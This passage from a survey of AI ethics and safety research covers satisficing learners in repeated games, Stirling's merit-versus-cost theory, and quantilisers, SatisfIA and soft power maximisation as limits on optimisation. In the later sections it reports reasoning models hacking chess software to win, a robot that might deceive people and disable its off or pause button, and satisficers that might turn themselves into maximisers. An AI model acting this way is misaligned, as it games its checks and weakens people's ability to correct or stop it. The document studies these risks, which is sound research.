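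The two branches differ only in which person dies. The words "do nothing" and "divert the train" help the reader but are not formally part of the game. Yet many philosophers and other people think that causing a death differs importantly from allowing one, and that diverting the train would be wrong. No solution concept that uses only the tree and its payoffs can draw this distinction.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at every decision point as passive. A solution concept could then treat harm from the other actions as worse than harm from the passive one. Somebody would still have to decide which action is passive, which is not always obvious. If a car is already moving towards a pedestrian, keeping the same speed requires no new command, but few people would say that doing so merely allows harm.

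Relationships raise a similar problem. In another example from their lecture, Conitzer and colleagues describe a doctor who can save either her own patient or someone else's. The payoffs can be the same either way, but many people would say she has a special duty to her own patient. What people deserve may also depend on events before the game began, such as a past crime. A solution concept like that of Letchford and colleagues may be able to account for conduct within the game, but the designer has to add any relevant conduct outside it to the game's description.

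The wording of a description can affect people's moral judgments even when the description is complete. Conitzer and colleagues note that a system meant to predict those judgments would have to reproduce such effects, while one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid them. They suggest training a machine-learning classifier on people's judgments, with the output of a moral solution concept as one of its inputs. Where people's judgments differ from that output, the other inputs could help identify what the game tree leaves out.

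## Good-enough learners in repeated games

A constrained maximiser or a Kantian player needs a description of the game before it can choose. Other agents start without one and learn to cooperate by repeating actions that have given them a good enough payoff. They build on satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s and which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best. Someone looking for a flat, for example, may decide what would be acceptable and take the first one that meets that standard. Simon called the standard an aspiration level, and for the agents described here it is a payoff. Some designers also use thresholds to limit the harm from a wrongly specified goal, but in repeated games thresholds matter because they affect whether players settle for a shared gain.

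### Keeping an action that pays enough

Karandikar and colleagues turned satisficing into a learning rule in 1998. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, describe it in two steps. A player repeats its last action if the payoff $r$ reached its aspiration level $\alpha$, and otherwise switches to the other action. It then moves the aspiration level towards the payoff it received:

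$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\,r$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the aspiration level moves one per cent of the way towards the latest payoff each round. The player needs to know only its own actions and payoffs. Unlike tit-for-tat, it does not need to see the other player's moves, or even know that there is another player.

Suppose two players in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma both have an aspiration level of 2.5. Mutual defection gives each of them 2, which is too low for both, so both switch to cooperation. That gives each of them 3, and they keep cooperating. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and keeps defecting, while the cooperator gets 1 and switches. Both now defect, and a round later both cooperate. Two players whose aspiration levels start above 3 alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until their aspirations have fallen below 3, and then they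 keep cooperating. But if both start at 2 or less, mutual defection is good enough for them, and they may never stop defecting.

### High aspirations that fall slowly

Stimpson and Goodrich extended the rule to a public goods game with $N$ players, who each divide $M$ units between a private goal and a shared one. A player who gives $u_i$ units to the shared goal gets

$$R_i = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j u_j - k\,u_i}{M(1-k)}$$

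The number $k$ measures how much players value private spending. It lies between $1/N$ and 1, so giving always lowers the giver's payoff, but everyone gains if all give. With two players, ten units and $k = 0.6$, each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by 0.025 and raises the other player's by 0.125.

| First gives | Second gives | First's payoff | Second's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
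| 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player now has eleven actions, so a dissatisfied player picks one at random instead of switching to "the other" action.

In one illustration, the players start with aspirations of 1.5 and 2. No outcome pays more than 1.25, so both choose at random, and their aspirations fall towards 0.5, the average payoff from random play. Once a player's aspiration is below 1.25, that player can be satisfied by exploiting the other. But the exploited player is still dissatisfied and keeps changing its contribution, so the exploitation soon ends, and only an outcome that satisfies both players can last. Their payoffs add up to a tenth of the units given, so both can get close to 1 only if both give nearly everything. If the two aspirations fall together, full cooperation satisfies both players once their aspirations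 reach 1. The next outcome to satisfy both, in which each gives 9 units, does so only once their aspirations reach 0.9.

The longer this interval lasts, the more likely the players are to find full cooperation during it. With $\lambda = 0.99$, aspirations take about 22 rounds to fall from 1 to 0.9. Two players choosing at random both give 10 once in 121 rounds on average, so their chance of doing so within 22 rounds is about 17 per cent. With $\lambda = 0.999$, they have about 223 rounds and an 84 per cent chance. The true chances are somewhat lower, because a player who is briefly satisfied with exploiting the other stops searching. Players who miss the interval can still find full cooperation later or settle close to it. Stimpson and Goodrich found that average payoffs in two-player games fell as the number of units rose to 20, but stayed fairly high.

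They also report that slow learning makes full cooperation likely if everyone starts with high and similar aspirations. Similarity matters because players with different aspirations can settle on another outcome. For example, if the first player still aspires to 1.04 when the second player's aspiration has fallen to 0.74, full cooperation would disappoint the first player, but both would accept the outcome in the third row of the table, where the first gives less and gets more. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, found a similar loss when agents set their starting aspirations after trial periods of different lengths. In a game with three players and three actions, the agents averaged about 0.85 instead of 1.

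### Comparison with learners that seek the best reply

Stimpson and Goodrich compared satisficers with two other kinds of learner. A belief-based learner estimates how the others will play and favours the actions with the highest expected payoff. In this game, giving a unit reduces the giver's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do, so the learner's beliefs make no difference and only the strength of its preference for higher payoffs matters. With five players, three units and $k = 0.6$, the average payoff falls as that preference gets stronger. It is 0.5 for learners with no preference, who choose at random, 0.36 for those with a moderate preference, and 0.012 for those with a strong one.

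Q-learners trained on the game's payoffs, without the moral rewards described earlier, usually ended in mutual defection too. When each player could only give everything or nothing, Crandall and Goodrich reported that Q-learners' cooperation rate was 40 per cent with two players, 35 per cent with three and 20 per cent with ten.

Satisficers did much better in small groups, but their advantage shrank as groups grew. With ten players and a moderate number of units, their average payoff fell towards 0.5, which is no better than random play. If each of ten players chooses at random between two actions, all ten cooperate about once in 1,024 rounds. With six actions each, they all give everything about once in 60 million rounds, and their aspirations will have fallen long before then. Slower learning helps, but Crandall and Goodrich found in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge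 Requirements Using Satisficing* (2004) that guaranteeing a given chance of success requires $\lambda$ to approach 1 exponentially as players are added.

### Selfish opponents and trusting ones

A satisficer also has to cope with players who never give anything. Against such a player in the two-player game above, giving nothing pays 0 and giving one unit pays −0.025. As the satisficer's aspiration sinks past 0, giving nothing is at first the only acceptable action. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that this remains so for at least $T$ rounds, where

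$$T \ge \log_\lambda\!\left(\frac{M-1}{M}\right) - 1$$

and that the satisficer learns to give nothing with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(\frac{M}{M+1}\right)^{T}$$

With ten units, this guarantees a probability of about 60 per cent at $\lambda = 0.99$ and more than 99.9 per cent at $\lambda = 0.999$. A satisficer that settles on giving one unit instead loses only 0.025 a round. The higher setting protects better, but learning takes about ten times as long.

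Cleverer opponents can manipulate a satisficer. Stimpson and Goodrich note that a coalition could do this, and in some games a single opponent can, by a method that Crandall and Goodrich call pumping. In one of their zero-sum games, the learner has a safe action that guarantees it 2 a round. The opponent first lets it settle on that action, then lets it earn 3 for a while, which raises its aspiration above 2. When the opponent goes back to allowing only 2, the payoff is below the learner's aspiration, so the learner tries its other action and the opponent makes it lose 9. This opponent could see the learner's aspiration level and next move. In a similar game, however, an ordinary learning algorithm without that information learned to exploit a satisficer with $\lambda = 0.99$, though not one with $\lambda = 0.999$.

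Even without such losses, a satisficer may accept a bad bargain. In the public goods game with two players and ten units, suppose its aspiration has fallen to 0.5 and its opponent can see past contributions. The opponent gives 6, except that it gives 0 in the round after the satisficer gives less than 10. Sooner or later the satisficer gives 10 while the opponent gives 6. The satisficer then receives 0.5 and the opponent 1.1, and because 0.5 meets the satisficer's aspiration, it keeps giving 10.

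Satisficers can also be exploiters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a satisficer with a high starting aspiration gets 3 or 4 from an unconditional cooperator. Once its aspiration drops below 4, it is satisfied the next time it defects, and it defects from then on. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator also exploits unconditional cooperators, but by design. Stimpson and Goodrich describe lowering one's aspirations as a way of showing respect for how one's choices affect others, but the agent lowers them only because its own payoffs fall short of them. It has no moral motive for cooperating, and does so only with partners that can keep the payoff from exploitation below its aspiration.

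### Other games and renewed aspirations

Crandall and Goodrich showed in 2004 that the same rule works in most non-zero-sum games. If players start with high aspirations and learn slowly enough, they reach an outcome that is Pareto efficient, or nearly so, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The exceptions include games in which one player has an action that always gives a fairly high payoff, because that player may settle on it before anyone finds something better.

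They also added "trembles", in which a player that has settled on an action occasionally raises its aspiration to just above the highest payoff it has seen and searches again. The player no longer needs a high starting aspiration, and it can adapt if the game changes. In a public goods game with two players and four actions, such players settled on full cooperation 86.6 per cent of the time and on an inefficient outcome 5 per cent of the time. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different place to meet, they settled on each place half the time. Crandall and Goodrich call such results fair, but they mean that payoffs reflect bargaining power. A player with more ways of getting a good payoff is harder to satisfy with a poor one, and may get more.

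In 2008, Crandall and Goodrich tested learners in games including a risky Stag Hunt, in which two stag hunters get 100 each, two hare hunters get 50 each, and a lone stag hunter loses 125. Satisficers learned to hunt the stag, while Q-learners and two other kinds of learner ended up hunting hares. In randomly generated games with two players and five actions, satisficers stopped changing their behaviour within about 100 rounds, while the other learners were still changing theirs after 15,000.

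Satisficers did poorly in two of the games. In Shapley's game, at most one player can win in any round, so no pair of actions satisfies both for long. Satisficers ended up playing at random and averaged about 33 each, although taking turns winning would have given them 50. In another game, the best joint outcome pays 100 to the first player and 75 to the second, but the first player also has a safe action that always pays 88. If both start with an aspiration of 100, the first player's aspiration falls to 88 before the second player's falls to 75. The first player then settles on the safe action and the second gets at most 50, so high starting aspirations are not always best.

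Crandall and Goodrich built SALT to deal with this. It is a satisficer that learns from experience which new aspiration levels have led to good payoffs. In the game with the safe action, it found the best joint outcome. It can also return to its maximin action when other aspirations have led to poor payoffs, which guarantees it a long-run average payoff close to its maximin value against any opponent, including one that uses pumping. SALT learns more slowly than the simpler rule, and other learners do better in purely competitive games.

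### Giving up negligible gains

A good-enough target can also preserve cooperation between agents that plan ahead. *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals* (Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi, 2023) describes a game in which a maximiser prevents a joint gain by pursuing tiny improvements. To illustrate with numbers, suppose Bob can take 1 for himself at once or pass the turn to Ann. Ann then receives 1 in every round she waits, until she ends the game by releasing 100 to Bob. Rewards lose half their value with each round of delay.

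If Ann waits four rounds, her rewards are worth 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, about 0.94 in total, and Bob's 100 is then worth about 3.1. But if Ann is a maximiser, she always gains a little by waiting one more round, so she never releases the money. Bob foresees this and takes 1, which leaves Ann with nothing. If she only wants a total of at least 0.9, she has no reason to wait beyond the fourth round, and Bob can safely pass her the turn.

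A good-enough target makes this outcome stable but does not guarantee it, because Ann would be just as satisfied if she waited forever. A single target also treats 0.9 as a success and 0.1 as a failure, with no finer distinctions. Rajasekaran and colleagues therefore let agents have several thresholds and try to meet as many as they can. Such an agent still prefers 0.9 to 0.5 if a threshold lies between them, but ignores improvements too small to cross one. The researchers proved that a computer can find the equilibria among such agents using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

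### Where the aspiration level comes from

All these designs depend on a sensible threshold. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, objected that Simon's aspiration levels are arbitrary. If the level is too low, the agent gives up payoffs it could have had, and if it is too high, no option qualifies. Finding a good level may require searching for the best payoffs, which satisficing was meant to avoid.

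Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examined what happens when the level is out of reach. They studied a single agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of success. Its rule gives option $i$ the value

$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the option's share of past trials, $\bar r_i$ is its average reward so far and $S$ is the aspiration level. The agent always picks the option with the highest value. If some option beats $S$, its value grows as the agent uses it more, so the agent tends to stay with it. If every option falls short, all the values are negative, and those of rarely tried options are closest to zero. The agent then keeps returning to them.

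Suppose two options succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time. With $S = 0.6$, only the better option is good enough, and the agent settles on it. With $S = 1$, both options fall short, by 0.2 and 0.6, and their values balance when the agent tries the better option three times as often as the worse one. It therefore keeps choosing the worse option a quarter of the time. With $S = 0.3$, both options are good enough, so the agent may settle on the worse one and hardly ever try the better one.

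In simulations with eight options, Shinriki and colleagues found that an agent with $S = 1$ never stopped exploring, and its losses grew steadily. The losses were much smaller when the agent could lower $S$ towards the best average it had observed as evidence accumulated that the other options were worse. The chances of success were fixed in these simulations, but in a game the payoffs also depend on the other players. An agent that lowers its aspiration too readily may then end up with the smaller share, as in the public goods game.

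### Weighing merits against costs

Wynn Stirling and his colleagues proposed to do without aspiration levels. In Stirling and colleagues' theory, an agent compares each option's merits with its own costs, and the option is good enough if the merits are at least as large. Formally, the agent divides one unit of merit among its options according to how well they serve its goal, and one unit of cost according to the resources they use. Option $u$ passes if

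$$p_S(u) \ge q\,p_R(u)$$

where $p_S$ is its share of merit, $p_R$ is its share of cost and $q$, usually 1, sets how strict the test is.

*Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby, 2008) illustrates the test with a choice among five cars. One car passes because it has 13.3 per cent of the total merit and 6.7 per cent of the total cost. Another has 26.7 per cent of the merit but fails because it has 33.3 per cent of the cost. An agent that added up scores for performance, reliability and affordability would rank these two cars equally.

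Because both sets of shares add up to 1, at least one option always passes when $q$ is 1 or less. This avoids an unattainable standard, but it also means something passes even when every option is terrible. The result can also depend on irrelevant alternatives. Adding a sixth, extremely expensive car lowers the rejected car's share of the total cost, so the rejected car may now pass.

With several agents, the theory lets one agent's preferences depend on another agent's preferences as well as on that agent's actions. For example, an agent may be willing to give up a parking space only if another driver badly wants it. Archibald and colleagues call this conditional altruism. Suppose the agent would always give way to a driver who wanted the space and never to one who did not. If the other driver puts 0.9 of her preference on having the space, the agent puts 0.9 of its own on giving way. Agents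 that cannot agree on an option can lower $q$ step by step until an option is good enough for all of them or one of them refuses to lower it further.

Stirling and colleagues applied the theory to the Prisoner's Dilemma by giving the players two traits, each between 0 and 1. Dissociation is their tendency to act independently of each other, and vulnerability is their willingness to take a risk for a better joint result. With $q = 1$, each player cooperates if vulnerability is greater than $(1 + \text{dissociation})/3$. If dissociation is 0.2, for instance, vulnerability must be above 0.4. Purely self-interested players, with a dissociation of 1 and a vulnerability of 0, defect as usual.

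The Ultimatum game is a harder test, because standard theory predicts that the proposer will offer as little as possible and the responder will accept, whereas people tend to make fair offers and refuse unfair ones. In Archibald and colleagues' version, the proposer can make only a high or a low offer. The proposer's greed is $\tau$ and the responder's indignation at low offers is $\delta$, both between 0 and 1. The high offer has merit $1-\tau$ and cost $\tau(1-\delta)$ for the proposer, since a greedy proposer likes it less but an easily offended responder makes it safer. With $q = 1$, it passes if

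$$\tau \le \frac{1}{2-\delta}$$

and otherwise the low offer passes. For the responder, accepting has merit $1-\tau\delta$ and cost $\tau\delta$, so it passes if $\tau\delta \le 1/2$.

| Greed | Indignation | Proposer's offer | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | Low | Accepts |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | High | Accepts |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Low | Refuses |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | High | Refuses |

The first three rows make sense. A fairly greedy proposer takes advantage of an easy-going responder but treats a touchier one well, and a very greedy proposer provokes a refusal. In the last row, the responder oddly turns down a high offer, because its test reflects the proposer's leanings rather than the offer actually made, and those leanings are 70 per cent towards the low offer. Accepting would pass the test only if the responder lowered $q$ to about 0.78.

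Archibald and colleagues treat greed and indignation as fixed traits of the players and do not claim that the model describes real people. A designer can set these traits as parameters, and they determine whether the agents share fairly, just as the aspiration level did for the simpler learners.

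## Limiting how hard a single agent optimises

Good-enough targets can help learners cooperate, and researchers also propose them as a remedy for reward hacking, which can happen even when an agent acts alone. A stated goal is only an approximate measure of what the designer wants, and the harder an agent pursues it, the more likely it is to find an action that scores well but does harm. Several designs therefore limit how hard the agent optimises.

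### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent trained to maximise its score kept going round in a small circle to collect the same reward and never finished the race. Language models behave similarly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite tests in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were supposed to beat a chess program. Once they inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

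Stronger optimisation makes this worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a loophole that gives it the highest possible score. An agent that picks the best of ten random plans has a 1 per cent chance of choosing such a plan. If it picks the best of a thousand, the chance is 63 per cent, and if it picks the best of ten thousand, it is almost certain to choose one.

Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work about the gap between the measure and the true goal. The effect of optimising harder depends mainly on whether extreme errors in the measure are more common than extreme successes at the goal. If extreme errors are rarer, the highest scores mostly reflect real success and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest-scoring options are mainly those with the largest errors.

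Nobody can tell in advance which case applies, since that would require a formula for the true goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting model size. The theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions, so the claim that the harmful case is a plausible default rests partly on judgment. Maier and colleagues also give no figure for the limit, and a designer who does not know the breaking point cannot be sure of stopping before it.

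### Power as a means to most ends

A badly specified goal is more dangerous if the agent also gathers power to pursue it. Many researchers expect agents to do this by default, because power is useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tests this idea with decision trees. On its simplest definition, an agent gains power when it can bring about everything it could before and something else.

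Suppose one action leads to outcome $x$, while another lets the agent choose later between $x$ and $y$. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, there is an even chance that it prefers $y$ and so takes the second action. Otherwise the two actions are equally good, and it is equally likely to pick either. The agent therefore keeps its options open three times in four. Tarsney proves that a maximiser with randomly generated preferences is always more likely than not to choose more power in this sense. The agent is practically certain to choose the extra power if it improves the agent's prospects whatever the agent wants, as more money or computing power might. Survival usually counts as power too, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, which is all it could do if destroyed.

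These results are of limited use for prediction, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney shows that many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the results are more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. His theorems also assume that the agent maximises, so they do not show whether a milder decision rule would help.

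### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such rule, the quantiliser. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and draws an action at random from what remains. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero probability under that distribution.

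Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantiliser. The actions that the quantiliser keeps have a total base probability of $q$, so their probabilities have to be divided by $q$ to add up to 1. An action at the cut-off may get less than this, and those below it get nothing. Hence

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

An action that the base takes once in 1,000 times is therefore taken at most once in 100 when $q$ is a tenth. If $c(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, and is never negative, multiplying by it and adding up gives

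$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

For example, suppose human traders hold their shares half the time, for a profit of 1. They make an ordinary trade 40 per cent of the time, for a profit of 2, and a skilled trade 9.9 per cent of the time, for a profit of 5. The remaining 0.1 per cent of the time, they make a trade that earns 100 but crashes the market and does 1,000 units of harm to others.

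| Decision rule | Expected profit | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the traders | 1.9 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantiliser, $q = 0.5$ | 2.8 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Quantiliser, $q = 0.1$ | 5.95 | 1% | 10 |
| Quantiliser, $q = 0.01$ | 14.5 | 10% | 100 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |

Most of the profit comes from skilled trades at $q = 0.1$ but from crashes at $q = 0.01$, so the higher score at the smaller $q$ is a sign of harm.

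Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that the guarantee's usefulness depends heavily on the hidden effects being only harmful. Suppose half of the base's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, so they cancel out on average. If the harmful half happens to score higher on the stated goal, a quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ always does 10 units of harm. The bound still holds for the harms counted alone, but the base was acceptable only because its benefits offset them. When hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only imitating the base has a guarantee.

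Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base. In all three, maximisers did badly by the true standard and quantilisers did better. The maximising car, rewarded for being far to the right, sat on the right-hand hill and ignored the finishing line. The one-legged robot, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to score for ever. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ did clearly better in the robot task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so it was a poor guide to where quantilisers would do well.

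### Where the bound fails to protect

The bound applies to a single draw, and an agent that draws afresh at every step can exceed it. Suppose an accident requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which people take once in 1,000 times, so that people cause the accident once in a billion attempts. An agent that quantilises each step with $q = 0.1$ can take each action once in 100 times and cause the accident once in a million attempts, which is 1,000 times as often. Drawing whole plans instead would limit the increase to a factor of 10, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent may meet. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for repeated decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent.

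A quantiliser's safety also depends on its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected harm. It also warns that lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. Ambitious tasks give designers a reason to lower it. If people hit on a successful plan only once in a million attempts, a quantiliser needs a $q$ of about a millionth to find one reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the base's expected harm. If the base treats all outcomes as equally likely, it doesn't reflect how unusual it would be to seize power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends results on power-seeking from maximising to several other decision rules, including quantilisation from a uniform base.

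Several quantilisers together can do more harm than the bound for one suggests. If a crash requires two traders to make the same rare trade, and human traders each make it independently once in 1,000 times, two of them will cause a crash once in a million times. Two quantilisers with $q = 0.1$ can cause one once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times as often. With $n$ agents, this factor is $(1/q)^n$.

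A quantiliser also has no particular tendency to cooperate. In the public goods game with ten players described earlier, suppose 60 per cent of people give their token and 40 per cent keep it. A quantiliser that ranks actions by its own payoff ranks keeping the token highest. With $q = 0.5$ it keeps the token 80 per cent of the time, and ten such agents produce an average total of 14, compared with 22 for ten people. With $q = 0.4$ or less it never gives the token. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

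### Aiming for a value instead of the maximum

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to do without a utility function. Its agents receive an "aspiration", a value or range that some measurable quantity should reach. A climate-managing system, for instance, might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing GDP. The simplest agents aim to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. Unlike a satisficer, which only has to reach a minimum, they would not accept the maximum.

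If two actions are worth 0 and 10, the agent meets an aspiration of 6 on average by choosing the first 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. But mixing extremes can be disastrous. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial temperature could get the right average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA therefore lets the agent mix more moderate actions and adjust its aspiration as events unfold.

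In one of the project's examples, an agent shops for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a two-in-three chance of getting it there in time. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The agent works backwards from the end of the day to calculate the lowest and highest expected number of apples that each action allows.

| Action | Lowest expected number | Highest expected number |
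|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the agent wants 3 apples on average and takes public transport, which lets it average between 2 and 4. Its aspiration is halfway between these limits, so it aims for the halfway point of what is possible in each situation that follows. If it reaches the market in time, it can get between 3 and 6 apples, so its new aspiration is 4.5 and it buys 3 or 6 with equal probability. If it arrives too late, it gets none. It arrives in time with probability two thirds, so it averages two thirds of 4.5, or 3 apples.

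In general, if an action allows expected totals from $l$ to $h$ and the agent's aspiration for it is $\alpha$, the relative position is $t = (\alpha - l)/(h - l)$. A following situation that allows totals from $l'$ to $h'$ then gets the aspiration

$$\alpha' = l' + t\,(h' - l')$$

When all the payoffs come at the end, $l$ and $h$ are the averages of the possible values of $l'$ and $h'$, so the average of the new aspirations is exactly $\alpha$. If no single action can achieve the current aspiration, the agent randomises between one that falls short and one that exceeds it. To get 1 apple on average, it can stay at home half the time and take public transport with an aspiration of 2 the other half.

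SatisfIA proves that this procedure meets any aspiration, whether a single total or a range, between the lowest and highest possible totals, provided the agent's model of the world is correct, has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. The guarantee covers only the average total. For example, the agent that wants one apple brings home either none or three. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. It approximates the possible combinations with simplices, which are triangles for two quantities and their higher-dimensional equivalents for more.

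### Using the remaining freedom for safety

Many plans can give a quantity a particular average value, but usually only one or a few maximise it. A designer who aims for a particular average can therefore favour safer plans, such as those that change the world less, involve less novel behaviour or leave the agent less able to alter its surroundings drastically. The hope is that such criteria will work without a detailed account of human values.

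Simple criteria can fail badly even in small problems. In another of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day, though harvesting two a day would be enough. A criterion that favours keeping the agent's aspiration near the middle of what remains possible makes it harvest six apples on each of the first two days. One that favours small daily changes makes it do nothing for four days, so it has to harvest six on each of the last two. Adding the criteria together still makes the agent harvest six on the first day. All of them are based on only one step ahead, so the team has turned to measures that take later actions into account, such as how much disorder the agent could cause if it tried.

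A combined safety score would itself be an imperfect measure, so strictly optimising it would again be subject to Goodhart's law. SatisfIA therefore recommends choosing among actions at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen.

In spring 2024, about a dozen people were working on the SatisfIA project for a few hours a week, mostly on theory and simulations in simple environments. The team described the project as exploratory and without clear conclusions. Its website lists about 15 volunteers, and the team was seeking funding, so its ideas have had little testing on the powerful systems they are meant for.

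### Softly maximising human power

Heitzig has since worked on a design that does have an objective function but pursues it less than fully. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI agent should increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals they do have. If $V(g)$ is the probability that a person can bring about goal $g$ when they try, their power, with the settings used in the experiment, is

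$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^2$$

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable choices count for more than unreliable ones.

The agent takes several people's power into account by trying to keep the sum of $2^{-W}$ over all of them low, where $W$ is a person's power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each give a sum of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. If one of them loses that bit, and with it their last real choice, their term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however much power the other gains. The agent therefore has a strong reason not to take away anyone's last real choice. It also counts future power and prefers to spread power evenly over time.

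The agent chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely. All scores are negative, and in the experiment an action was 32 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score twice as far below zero. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule over full maximisation partly because their measure may miss some important aspect of power, which full maximisation could then destroy. Unlike a quantiliser, the agent has no trusted base distribution to limit how often it takes a harmful action.

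The experiment used a small grid in which a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a test with one person in a very simple world.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what the objective would imply in other situations. The robot would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, offer people a manageable number of options and usually share resources evenly. But it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. It can also seek to preserve itself as a means of increasing human power. It would often disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot cannot help anyone, and it might disable its pause button too if it considered itself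 very helpful.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a good-enough target offers little protection if an agent can rewrite itself. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with an expected result of at least 9 paperclips. A maximiser's decisions give an expected result at least as high as a satisficer's, so if the target is within reach, the satisficer would accept a plan to turn itself into a maximiser. That plan may also be the simplest one to find.

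A commenter supplied a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally, who wants at least 9 paperclips on average, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected result is $(8 + 9)/2 = 8.5$, which is below her target. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and expect $(8+10)/2 = 9$, which meets it.

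The example depends on Sally judging each move separately. If she chose a whole strategy at the start and kept to it, like McClennen's resolute chooser, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. She would act like a maximiser in this game but could still choose freely among acceptable strategies in others. Another objection is that a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would also meet the target. Whether the agent changes therefore depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans, which a threshold alone does not determine.

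An agent whose utility is capped at 9 paperclips would turn down a tiny chance of an enormous number of paperclips, but it would still maximise its utility, and might keep recounting its paperclips to become more certain that it had enough. Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda* avoids this by setting the required probability of success well below 100 per cent.

An upper limit gives the agent a better reason to stay as it is. An agent that wants between 8 and 11 paperclips would miss its target if it became a paperclip maximiser. But it could still meet the target by getting another agent to maximise something for it, and SatisfIA leaves ruling this out for later. MIRI replies that a quantiliser is unlikely to hand decisions to a maximiser if doing so has a very low probability under the base distribution. This protection depends on how good the base distribution is, and *Embedded Agency*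 objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

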